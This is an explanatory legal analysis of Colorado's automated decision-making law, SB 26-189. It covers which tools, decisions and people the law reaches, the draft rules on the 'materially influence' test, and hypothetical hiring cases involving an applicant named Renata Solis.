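# Obligations under Colorado's automated decision-making law, SB 26-189

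## What the law is and how it replaced the 2024 AI Act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is a state law on the use of software in decisions about people. It mainly benefits job applicants, would-be tenants and borrowers whom a business turns down with a program's help. For decisions made from 1 January 2027, the business has thirty days to tell them what part the program played in the refusal. They can then ask how to obtain the personal data behind the decision and correct errors in it. They can also ask for a review by a person with the power to change the decision, so far as that is commercially reasonable. The law applies to seven "covered domains": education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

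SB 26-189 does not give a rejected applicant the right to keep software out of the decision. California's rules on such tools, which start on the same day, require a business, with some exceptions, to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The Colorado applicant also cannot sue under SB 26-189, because only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

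### Developers, deployers and consumers

The law defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, from personal data for use in making, guiding or assisting a decision about an individual. Duties apply only to a covered ADMT, one that materially influences a consequential decision. Roughly, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, and the decision must concern a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of the seven domains.

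A developer is a business that makes or sells a covered ADMT or a component meant for one, or that modifies an ADMT so that it becomes covered. A deployer is a business that uses a covered ADMT in its decisions about people. A consumer is the person the decision is about, and the term includes employees and job applicants.

In a hypothetical case, Renata Solis of Pueblo applies in January 2027 for a dispatcher's job at a trucking company that licenses a résumé-screening program from a software vendor. The program scores her 41 out of 100, a recruiter reads the score, and the company rejects her on 1 February. If the score materially influenced the rejection, the vendor is the developer, the trucking company is the deployer, and Solis is the consumer.

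The vendor's duties come first and do not depend on Solis applying. The vendor must make available to the trucking company a statement of the program's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it (so far as the vendor knows them), its known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. It must also supply what the company needs for its own disclosures and notify the company of material updates.

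The trucking company must first give Solis a pre-use notice, which clearly states that it uses a covered ADMT in such decisions. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough. Because the rejection is an adverse outcome, the company must then give her an adverse-outcome disclosure by 3 March. It must describe the decision and the program's role in plain language, provide a simple process for requesting more information, and explain her rights.

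The company must take the remaining steps only if Solis requests them. She can ask for instructions for obtaining and correcting her data. She can also ask for meaningful human review, in which a trained person with authority to override the decision considers the evidence and does not default to the program's output. Both firms must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

The deployer has to pass on the tool's name, its version and the sources of its data only to the extent that the developer has supplied this information. If the developer has supplied little, Solis may get an incomplete answer, even from an employer that is doing its best.

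### What the 2024 Act required

SB 26-189 replaced Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act of 2024. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes the 2024 act as a protection against algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions by "high-risk" artificial intelligence systems. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability, that resulted from the use of an AI system.

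The 2024 Act's central duty was for developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A firm that met the Act's more specific requirements earned a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. For deployers, those requirements included a risk-management program, a standing policy and process for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination over the life of a system. Deployers also had to complete impact assessments, written studies of a system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, every year and after any substantial modification.

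The 2024 Act would have required Solis's prospective employer to examine its screening program for bias even if no one complained, whereas SB 26-189 requires the employer to tell her about the program and answer her requests. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the duty of care among the most controversial parts of the old law, and the legislature removed all of them. The same list includes "detailed consumer disclosures", which overstates the change. The new law still requires an explanation after an adverse outcome, and the Attorney General's draft rules would require that explanation to be quite detailed.

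| Matter | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programs and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
| Decisions about legal services | Covered | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Kept, with changed contents |
| Notice before a decision and explanation after an adverse one | Required | Kept; explanation due within 30 days |
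| Correction of data and human review | Review where technically feasible | Kept; review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement by the Attorney General alone | Yes | Kept |
| Cure period (time to correct a violation before a lawsuit) | No guaranteed period | Added: 60 days in most cases, until 2030 |
| Contract terms shifting a firm's own liability for discrimination | No rule | Added: such terms are void |
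| Attorney General's rules | Optional | Added: mandatory on adverse-outcome disclosures and consumer rights |

The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls the new law "narrower and more operational", which is a fair description of its duties, but the law protects more people than the 2024 Act did. The 2024 Act protected Colorado residents. By the law firm ZwillGen's reading, the new definition of a consumer also includes any employee of a party doing business in Colorado and anyone, wherever they live, whom such a business evaluates for a job or other opportunity in the state.

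### Delay, working group and passage

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with public reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on how to divide liability between the firms that build AI systems and the firms that use them. They passed only a postponement, SB 25B-004, which moved the effective date to 30 June 2026.

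The governor convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, which published its proposal for the replacement law in March 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the 2024 Act had used a broad definition of an AI system, in line with the European Union's AI Act and the principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The working group borrowed its terms from data privacy law and focused its proposal on technology that processes personal information to help make decisions about individuals. The legislature adopted that definition almost unchanged, replacing "any technology" with "a technology" and "personal information" with "personal data".

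The group also changed the test for which tools are regulated. Under the 2024 Act, a system was a "substantial factor" if it assisted a decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The replacement term, "materially influence", sets a higher bar, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which reprints the firm's analysis. The main difference in the enacted text is that the output must affect the outcome, not just be capable of doing so.

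Senators Rodriguez and Coleman and Representatives Duran and Bacon sponsored the bill, which had co-sponsors from both parties and passed in May. By then the AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 Act in federal court. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration was still singling out that Act in July, after its repeal.

The governor approved SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the official session law, though some accounts give a different date. The act also appropriates $46,190 to the Department of Law, the Attorney General's agency, for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. That is a small sum for a law that covers employers, landlords, lenders and schools across the state, although the duties apply for only half of that year.

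### When the law takes effect

SB 26-189 applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must adopt rules on adverse-outcome disclosures and on consumer rights by that date, but the duties in the statute begin even if the rules are late. Davis Polk describes the start as conditional on the Attorney General finishing the rules in time, but the session law contains no such condition.

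The repeal of the 2024 Act is in the same section of the bill as the new duties, so it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the bill leaves the 2024 Act on the books for six months after that Act's own start date of 30 June 2026. In practice the old law has not been enforced, and Zweifel-Keegan calls it "never implemented".

The second looks like a numbering error. The legislature brought a few provisions into force on passage so that rulemaking could begin. The list of those provisions includes the two mandatory rulemaking clauses, but it has subsection (6) of the enforcement section, on joining parties to lawsuits, where one would expect subsection (5), the Attorney General's general power to make rules. Rules on "materially influence" rely on that general power. The error may not matter much, because the Department of Law also cites its rulemaking powers under the 2024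 Act and the Colorado Consumer Protection Act.

### The rulemaking

The Colorado Department of Law began preparing rules in June 2026 with *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), a paper that also covers a separate law on chatbots, HB 26-1263. The Department announced five aims: to promote consumer rights, clarify ambiguities, make compliance efficient, harmonize with other legal frameworks and leave room for innovation.

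The legislature had left much open, and the Department asked for comment on what makes human review "meaningful", whether cost, company size or the volume of decisions should determine what is "commercially reasonable", and how long a deployer should have to answer a request for personal data. The comment period ran from 15 June to 13 July, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026).

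On 11 August the Colorado Department of Law filed its proposed rules (the "August draft") as 4 CCR 904-6. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the rule on material influence, the most disputed point. Under Standard 1, a tool's output falls outside the law only if its effect on the decision was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, the output falls outside the law if it was not a "substantial factor", which may be the case if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that, given how businesses now use these tools, Standard 2 would make it easier to argue that a tool falls outside the law.

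The Department also asked who should be responsible for the deployer's duties when an outside vendor runs the tool. It gave the example of an employer that relies on the output of an ADMT operated by a staffing agency. If Solis had applied through such an agency, the statute alone would not make clear whether the agency or the employer owed her the explanation.

The Department issued its revised text on 6 October, after promising it by 23 September. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, responded to this draft on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber welcomed the Department's choice of Standard 2, but not its decision to keep the start date of 1 January 2027. Instead of a delay, the Department offered an assurance in its cover letter that the Attorney General would concentrate on "egregious and intentional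 violations" while businesses came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations under them. The Chamber is an interested party, but it is right about the letter's legal effect, and a business that relies on the letter could still face enforcement.

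Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for changes at the public hearing on 26 October, including more time to comply. Consumer advocates took the opposing side. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility, according to EPIC. Written comments were due by the end of the hearing.

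No final rules had been found by early December. Writing on 20 November for privacy professionals preparing for the new year, Zweifel-Keegan described California's regulations as finalized but set out Colorado's duties from the statute. Under Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act, a permanent rule ordinarily takes effect twenty days after publication, so the rules would have to be published by 12 December to bind businesses on 1 January.

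The statute is final, but its duties do not bind developers or deployers until 1 January 2027. The October draft of the rules, the latest known version, replaced the August draft but is still a proposal that the Attorney General can change before adoption. The two drafts are best compared by subject because some rule numbers changed. For example, the presumption of material influence moved from Rule 6.2 to Rule 6.1.

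## Which tools, decisions and people are covered

Renata Solis has rights under SB 26-189 only if her case passes a series of tests, most of them in section 6-1-1701 of the Colorado Revised Statutes. The screening program must be an ADMT, the decision must be consequential and in one of the seven covered domains, Solis must be a consumer, and the program's output must materially influence the decision. If her case fails any test, the trucking company has no obligations to her under this law, but discrimination law still applies.

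The Attorney General's rules fill in some of the definitions. The Attorney General adopted them on 19 November, but they were not yet final as of 3 December, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a piece for recruiters. The adopted text therefore replaces the October draft as the version to follow.

### Is the tool an ADMT?

An ADMT's output can be a score, ranking, prediction, recommendation, classification or "other information". The tool produces it from personal data, which is information that one can reasonably link to an identifiable person.

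The definition covers software that doesn't use artificial intelligence. If the trucking company used a fixed formula that gave Solis ten points for each year of dispatching experience, the software running it would still be an ADMT because it would compute a score from her data. Many companies had listed their AI systems to prepare for the 2024 Act, and a lawyer on The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Colorado's New ADMT Act* (2026) advised them to rethink that analysis and look at ADMT more broadly.

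This broad definition could cover most of the software in an office, so the Colorado General Assembly excluded fourteen kinds of technology by name. Many are infrastructure, such as firewalls, anti-virus programs, data storage, networking and web hosting, which handle personal data without evaluating anyone. The list also includes calculators, databases, spell-checkers and filters for spam and robocalls. An applicant-tracking system that only stores Solis's résumé is a database. If the vendor adds a feature that scores the stored résumés, the company can hardly use the database exclusion to exempt the scores, although the statute does not address mixed products.

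The law excludes a spreadsheet only if it requires human analysis and does not use machine learning, foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or large language models. A recruiter who types interview scores into a spreadsheet and compares the totals is outside the law. The exclusion does not apply to a spreadsheet that labels everyone scoring below 60 as rejected without anyone analysing the result, or to one with a built-in AI assistant that grades the applicants.

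The law also excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information, probably because a person still reads the material and forms the judgment. The tool must serve "human review of administrative processing", but the drafters probably meant "human review or administrative processing". Read literally, the exclusion would apply to a program that summarizes administrative paperwork but not to one that summarizes résumés.

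The slip may do little harm, because the definition of a consequential decision contains a similar exclusion without the error. That exclusion covers using an ADMT to summarize, organize or present information for human review, as long as the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

### General-purpose chatbots

The provider of a general-purpose chatbot cannot know everything its customers will ask it to do. The law therefore excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content, but it sets two conditions:

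- No person has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision.
- The technology is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits the use of its content in a consequential decision. (An acceptable use policy is the part of a provider's terms that limits what customers may do with a product.)

A provider must meet both conditions to keep the exclusion. It loses it if it has no such policy, even if it never promotes its chatbot for hiring, or if it has the policy but advertises the chatbot as a recruiting assistant.

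The statute does not directly address a customer who ignores the policy. The policy condition is still met, because the policy exists. But the words "intended by a person" are not limited to the provider. An employer that uses the chatbot to choose between applicants intends it for a consequential decision, so on a literal reading the exclusion no longer applies to that use. The employer then becomes a deployer if the chatbot's answer materially influences the choice. The opposite reading would let an employer avoid its duties to applicants by breaking its contract with the provider, which the legislature probably did not want.

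The provider is in a safer position than the employer. It owes documentation only for uses the tool was marketed, configured, sold or licensed for, and a policy that forbids using the tool for consequential decisions is good evidence that hiring was not one of those uses. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, still asked the Department of Law for rules confirming two points: that a customer's own configuration or intent does not remove the provider's exclusion, and that a general prohibition in the terms of service is enough without active monitoring. The law's text already supports the point about monitoring, since it requires a policy and does not mention enforcing it.

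This division of duties could leave the applicant with a poor explanation, because the employer would have to describe the chatbot's role in her rejection without documentation from the provider.

### Is the decision consequential?

A consequential decision can concern access, eligibility, selection, compensation, or the provision of the opportunity or service itself. Rejecting Solis is a decision about selection. If the company had hired her, setting her wage would have been a decision about compensation. The definition also includes "actions", so it can cover a step before the final choice, such as dropping her from the pool before interviews.

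A price or other term is covered only if it meets two conditions. The business must set it differently for different people, and the difference must be reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny a person's access, or to fundamentally alter it in some other way. A landlord who charges every tenant $1,600 for the same kind of apartment does not meet the first condition. Charging Solis $15 a month more than her neighbour meets the first condition, but the sum is unlikely to keep her out. Requiring her to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one might well do so.

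The statute sets no amount or percentage. Because it refers to the effect on "the consumer's" access, the same surcharge could count for a tenant with little money but not for a wealthy one. An example in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* suggests a fairly low threshold. In it, a landlord set a tenant's deposit at $2,500 because she lacked recent rental history, when other tenants had paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for an apartment of the same size. The draft required an adverse-outcome disclosure, even though some other tenants had paid just as much.

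The definition has nine exclusions. Some of them hold whatever effect the tool has, while others lapse once it materially influences the result.

| Excluded from "consequential decision" | Does the exclusion survive if the tool materially influences the result? |
|---|---|
| Low-stakes or routine decisions, such as scheduling, classroom personalization and customer-service triage | No |
| Routine academic administration and student support | No |
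| Summarizing, organizing or presenting information for human review | Not if the influence comes from a score, ranking or other inference |
| Narrow procedural tasks and data processing | No, on the natural reading |
| Spreadsheets that need manual human analysis and use no machine learning | Yes |
| Advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, spam filtering, system reliability and controls on money laundering and terrorist financing | Yes |
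| Compliance with economic sanctions | Yes, but facial recognition qualifies only if its sole purpose is to confirm identity |
| Fraud prevention, including identity verification | Yes |

The exclusions for routine work add little to the material-influence test, though they may reassure a school that uses software to pick reading exercises. If shift-planning software cuts an hourly worker's shifts, it affects her pay, so the exclusion may no longer apply even if her employer regards the planning as routine scheduling.

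The exclusion for advertising matters more. Under it, the trucking company can use software to choose who sees its job advertisement without making a consequential decision. A qualified dispatcher who never saw the advertisement therefore has no rights under SB 26-189, even if the software left her out because of her age. The legislature gave no reason for the exclusion, but it may be that a person who has not applied has received no refusal for the company to explain.

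The word "search" could cause disputes, because a recruiter who searches a résumé database may get back a ranked list of people. The word appears alongside advertising and content moderation, so it more likely refers to search services that consumers use, but a vendor could still argue that it also covers résumé searches.

The exclusion for fraud and security systems has a clearer justification, since a detailed explanation could teach a fraudster how to avoid detection. Another part of the act supports this reading by excusing businesses from disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention or cybersecurity programs. But the exclusion can also hurt honest people. If a landlord's identity check mistakes Solis for someone else and the landlord turns her away, the law may not cover the refusal, and she may never learn the reason. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers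 all fraud prevention or only controls that state or federal law requires.

### Does the decision fall in a covered domain?

The act covers employment only where it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, as the dispatcher's job would. If the company had wanted Solis as an independent owner-driver, the law would not cover its choice, even if it relied heavily on her score. The act takes its definitions of employee and employer from Colorado's wage law, so the company could not settle the question just by calling her a contractor. The act also covers decisions about existing employees. The August draft gave the example of a software developer whom a program does not recommend for promotion.

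Housing means the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado, which excludes commercial leases and homes in other states. Insurance includes decisions about whether to offer cover, pricing and claims, although many insurers and health-care providers have their own exemptions. The act also lists essential government services and public benefits, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" and does not specify whether that includes a county office that decides benefit claims.

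The statute does not define "financial or lending service." The August draft defined it as extending credit or a loan, transmitting or exchanging funds, providing deposit or checking accounts, cashing checks, or offering installment payment plans. It did not mention brokerage accounts or investment advice. Crenshaw asked the Department to remove installment plans, arguing that paying for a phone in installments is not lending in the traditional sense.

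Debt collection was harder to classify. The August draft gave the example of a bank that uses an ADMT to send a customer's credit-card debt to collections, but Crenshaw pointed out that the example did not fit the draft's own definition. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, asked the Department to exclude the servicing, maintenance and collection of accounts altogether.

Crenshaw was right about the mismatch, but the statute gives SIFMA's request little support. The statute's provision on creditor notices refers to consequential decisions involving the "servicing" of credit, so the legislature evidently thought servicing could produce such decisions. Staney links to a legal commentary on the adopted rules, and according to its title, servicing and collections "are in", so the industry also seems to have lost the argument.

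### Is the person a consumer?

The act uses the Colorado Privacy Act's definition of a consumer, a Colorado resident acting in an individual or household context. It expands that definition to include job applicants who live in Colorado, employees, and people being evaluated for opportunities in the state.

Solis qualifies as an applicant who lives in the state. A New Mexico resident applying for the same job also qualifies, because the job is in Colorado. If Solis applied for a job in Texas with a company that also does business in Colorado, the law would still protect her as a resident job applicant. The hardest case is a worker in Ohio whose employer does some business in Colorado. The law doesn't say an "employee" must live in Colorado, so a literal reading includes her, but a court might hesitate to apply a Colorado statute to a promotion in Ohio.

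SIFMA asked for a rule that would limit the term, in employment, to positions located in Colorado. That would sensibly resolve the Ohio case, but it would also remove Solis's protection when she applies for the job in Texas. That second result conflicts with the statute, which includes resident applicants wherever the job is. The Attorney General can clarify the act by rule but cannot exclude a group that the legislature included.

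### Four cases at the boundary

A **résumé summarizer** condenses Solis's résumé into one paragraph, which the recruiter reads before deciding. This use is probably outside the law, even though a summary that omits her best job could keep her from getting an interview. If the program adds a remark such as "weak match" or "unlikely to stay", that remark is a classification or a prediction, and the exclusion does not apply if it materially influences the decision.

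A **résumé ranker** scores Solis 41 out of 100 and places her below other applicants. The statute lists scoring and ranking as examples of how an output can affect an outcome, and no exclusion clearly fits. The August draft assumed that an employer uses a covered ADMT when a program picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer's remaining defence is that the score did not materially influence its decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in August that the test the Department chose for material influence would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

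A program that sets the asking rent for an empty apartment from local market prices is not an automated decision-making technology (ADMT) if it uses no personal data and its output is not about an individual. It becomes an ADMT when it adjusts the rent or deposit for an applicant, Solis, because of her rental history. Whether that decision is consequential depends on how much the extra cost is likely to limit her access to the apartment.

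A recruiter at the trucking company pastes five résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best two, which the chatbot's acceptable use policy forbids. The better reading is that the exclusion does not apply, because of the recruiter's purpose, and that the company owes Solis the same notice and explanation as if it had bought a ranking program. If the recruiter only asks the chatbot to put the résumés into a common format, the company can rely on the exclusion for organizing information. An employer that lets staff use chatbots as they like could therefore become a deployer without knowing it.

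### The dispute over breadth

The Chamber of Commerce objects that the definitions reach ordinary business activity. In September Crenshaw argued that they are broader than those in California's rules, Connecticut's law and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. He said the law might cover tools for scheduling, performance tracking and attendance monitoring, and warned that small firms might stop using AI tools or leave the Colorado market. The text gives some support to the concern about small firms, because the act sets no minimum revenue or headcount for a deployer. California's rules, by contrast, apply only to businesses already covered by the state's privacy law, which Zweifel-Keegan says may leave out many automated systems.

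Several of the Chamber's requests would exclude decisions that the legislature plainly meant to include. Crenshaw asked the Department to exclude credit underwriting under federal law from the definition of a consequential decision. But the act specifies how creditors can combine its notices with federal ones, a provision that would have little purpose if credit decisions were exempt. He also wanted to exclude decisions that affect many people uniformly, including "broad eligibility criteria". The law's pricing test already excludes uniform prices, but a landlord who rejects Solis under a general income rule has still made a decision about her.

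In October Crenshaw asked the Department to confirm that tools applying fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cutoffs, are not covered ADMTs, because they exercise no discretion of their own. The argument has some merit, since an employer that rejects everyone without a commercial driving licence chose the rule and the software only carries it out. But the statutory test is whether a tool computes an output from personal data, and the statute does not mention discretion. The August draft's examples also included a simple cutoff, a program that denied a homebuyer a grant because her income was above a $75,000 limit.

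Consumer groups want the law to cover more. In comments filed for the October hearing, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the advocacy group Fairplay urged the Department to strengthen the rules. The best argument for broader coverage is that a simple tool can harm a person as much as a sophisticated one. If a database wrongly records that Solis has no licence, a cutoff rule will reject her every time, and she cannot correct the record if she does not know the rule exists. An exemption for fixed rules would also reward vendors for presenting their products as checklists.

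Simple tools are also the easiest to explain. A company that rejected Solis for lack of a licence can explain why in a sentence, while a company that relied on a score of 41 may have to ask its vendor what it means. The Chamber's objection is stronger for workplace software such as shift planners and attendance monitors, because an employer may not realize that a routine output has begun to affect someone's pay.

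## When a tool's output materially influences a decision

An employer that scores job applicants with software can avoid coverage under SB 26-189 mainly by showing that the score did not materially influence its decisions.

### The two conditions

Under section 6-1-1701(13), a tool's output materially influences a decision only if someone uses it as a "non-de minimis factor" (one that is not too small to matter) in making the decision and it affects the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", which would probably include using a program to copy an applicant's address into a rejection letter.

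An output can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a recruiter takes an applicant's low score seriously but would have rejected her anyway because she lacks a required licence. The score was more than a trivial factor, but it arguably did not affect the outcome. Now suppose a tool's score makes up 5% of an applicant's total mark and puts her just behind a rival. The score affected the outcome, but the employer could call it a trivial factor.

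The second condition could mean that the output must have changed the result, so that the applicant would have got an interview without it, or only that the output changed how the employer reached the result. The words "affects the outcome" support the first, stricter reading. But the statute then lists ranking and scoring as examples, and ends the list with "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made", which supports the looser reading. So does the timing of the pre-use notice, which an employer must give before it uses the tool to influence a decision, when nobody can know whether the output will change the result.

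The definition of an adverse outcome also contains a puzzling sentence about material influence. When a decision imposes materially worse prices or terms, "the decision outcome materially influences price" and the other terms. Read literally, this is close to a tautology, since a decision to charge more obviously influences the price. The drafters may have wanted to spare tenants and borrowers an argument over whether software influenced a worse price. But the sentence refers to the outcome of the decision, not the output of the tool, so a landlord could reasonably reply that it doesn't settle whether the tool influenced the price or terms.

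### The two standards of August

The legislature allowed the Attorney General to clarify the test with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". In August the Colorado Department of Law offered two standards, both with the same presumption. It applies to an output that constrains a set of options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction or other inference. The Department would presume that such an output materially influenced the decision if:

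- it pertains to the person the decision is about;
- the decision-maker reviews it before or during the decision, or it screens the data that the decision-maker gets to see; and
- it is consistent with the outcome.

An "other inference" is an opinion, a characterization or a conclusion that is not objective. A program makes one when it describes an applicant as "likely to leave within a year," but not when it only reports that the applicant's résumé lists four years of dispatching experience.

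The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the Attorney General to the business, which has to show that a score did not matter. The two standards differ in what the business must show.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "de minimis factor" | A factor with only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact on the outcome | A factor that is not a substantial factor in the decision |
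| If other factors weighed more | Not enough by itself to make the output de minimis | May be enough, if those factors were independent of the output and played a significantly larger role |
| What to consider | Whether the decision-maker reviewed the output first, saw the primary evidence, judged independently and reached the same result as the tool | Whether the decision-maker analysed other information, how much it weighed, whether it fits the outcome, and the decision-maker's expertise and authority |
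| Evidence against the presumption | A judgment recorded before the output was available; a decision-maker who never viewed the output; a decision at odds with it; a documented and consistently applied cutoff; or other persuasive evidence of independence | An independent review of substantial information; an outcome consistent with that information; authority to decide on that basis; and the understanding to do so |

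The Department joined the items of evidence in Standard 1 with "or" and those in Standard 2 with "and". An employer under Standard 2 may therefore have to prove all four items, although the introductory wording, that relevant evidence "may show" them, leaves this open to argument. Standard 2 is more lenient about the output's influence, which can be real and still count as de minimis, but it requires more of the person who makes the decision.

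Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of the statute. Few people would call a factor "de minimis" if it accounted for a quarter of a decision, but it might be under Standard 2 if independent factors accounted for the other three quarters. The statute already excludes trivial uses in a separate paragraph, which would add little if "de minimis" only meant trivial. This is weak support for reading "not de minimis" as "substantial", however, because legislatures often repeat themselves to be safe.

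The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that weights a tool's score equally with the scores of the employees who interviewed the applicant. The draft prescribes how the employer should explain this to an unsuccessful candidate, so the Department evidently regarded such a tool as covered.

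The answer is less obvious when there are several interviewers. Suppose an employer hires anyone who averages at least 75. Four interviewers give a candidate 78, 76, 77 and 78, and the tool gives her 61. The interviewers' scores average 77.25, but the tool's score lowers the overall average to 74, so she is rejected. The interviewers' scores alone would have got her hired, so the rejection is not consistent with the other information, and the employer cannot supply the second item of evidence under Standard 2. This is true even though the employer could say that the interviewers played a significantly larger role because they contributed four fifths of the mark.

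### The October draft and the adopted rule

According to Crenshaw's (2026) comments for the Chamber of Commerce, the October draft used Standard 2 and kept the words "significantly larger role" in its definition of a de minimis factor. The draft also drew on Standard 1 by letting a business rebut the presumption with a consistently applied hard cutoff or other evidence from the time of the decision.

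According to Staney, the adopted text restores the presumption in Rule 6.2 and puts the examples in Rule 6.3. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence when an output such as a score or rank is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". As under Standard 2, the employer can respond with evidence that someone with authority and expertise independently reviewed substantial information. The adopted text adds that this person must have "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review. It also lists a decision inconsistent with the output as evidence for the employer.

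In one of the examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The rule still presumes that the score materially influenced the decision, because the manager saw it while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of the review. Staney quotes Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

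As Staney describes it, the adopted presumption does not require the decision to agree with the tool's output. Both August standards and the October draft did require agreement, and the Chamber asked the Department to strike that condition. If the Attorney General struck it, the presumption may have become broader, since it would also cover a decision that went against the score until the employer produced evidence of the disagreement.

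### Eighty-seven applicants

After the trucking company rejects her, Renata Solis applies for a dispatcher's job with an employer in Denver. There are 87 applicants, and a vendor's tool scores each of them from 0 to 100. A recruiter interviews the applicants with the ten highest scores, the lowest of which is 78, and does not open the other 77 files. Solis scores 61, and the employer rejects her. The employer has not bought a consumer report on her, such as a credit or background check, so the federal notice rules for those reports do not apply.

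Under Standard 1, the score is clearly more than a trifling factor because the recruiter relied on the ranking before deciding, reached the same result as the tool, and saw no primary evidence about Solis. The presumption also applies because the score is about Solis, was used to screen the files the recruiter read, and is consistent with her rejection.

If the software displayed only the ten best candidates, the employer might argue that the recruiter never viewed Solis's score, since Standard 1's list of rebuttal evidence includes a decision-maker who "did not view the ADMT output". Read on its own, that item would excuse the employers that delegate most to their software. But the presumption expressly covers outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees. The evidence must also show that the output was de minimis or played no part in the decision, and the ranking was the only reason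 nobody read Solis's file.

The result is the same under Standard 2. The employer cannot claim that other information played a larger role, because the recruiter had no other information about Solis. The recruiter's authority and experience do not help the employer, since the recruiter did not apply them to her. The adopted rule should also lead to this result, because even if its presumption were limited to scores that a person has looked at, the statute lists "constraining" and "ranking" as ways to affect an outcome.

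Fisher Phillips was therefore right to tell employers in August to expect the law to cover a tool that ranks or scores people, whichever standard the Department chose. SIFMA, a securities industry group, asked the Department to recognize that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. That position is easier to defend when the sorting sends a file to a person than when it keeps the file from reaching one, as with Solis.

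The employer would have a better defence if it had a fixed requirement that Solis did not meet. Suppose it had decided in advance to interview only people with two years of dispatching experience and had applied that requirement to everyone, and Solis had one year. Standard 1 treats such a cutoff as evidence against material influence, as did the October draft. The employer must have documented the requirement beforehand, so it cannot rely on one it comes up with after she complains.

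### When the recruiter reads every file first

Now suppose the recruiter reads all 87 files before seeing any score. The answer depends on what happens next.

In one version, the recruiter writes down ten names, then opens the scores and keeps to the list, which does not include Solis. If the decision was final before the scores appeared, the presumption does not arise. If the recruiter could still change the list, the presumption may arise, but the employer can rebut it under either standard. The recruiter recorded a judgment before the output was available, as Standard 1 suggests, and independently reviewed substantial information, as Standard 2 requires.

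In another version, the recruiter reads the files, writes nothing down, opens the scores and invites the ten people with the highest ones. The employer has little defense under Standard 1, even if the recruiter sincerely believes the files mattered more, because it is not enough that other factors carried more weight. Under Standard 2, the employer can point out that a qualified recruiter with authority to choose read substantial information about Solis, and that her file may have been consistent with a rejection. But its claim that the files played a significantly larger role than the scores is weak, because the final list matches the tool's list exactly.

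In a third version, Solis is ninth on the recruiter's handwritten list, and the recruiter drops her after seeing the 61. The tool changed the result, and the employer owes her an explanation under both standards. Under Standard 2, the recruiter's assessment contradicts the rejection, so the employer cannot show that the outcome was consistent with the other information. This depends on the list, because if the recruiter had never written the choice down, or had thrown the list away, the third version would look just like the second.

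The adopted rule's time requirement would affect all three. A recruiter who spends four minutes on each of 87 files needs almost six hours. One who finishes in 40 minutes has spent less than 30 seconds on each, and the employer would struggle to call that a review of substantial information.

### Agreement between score and outcome

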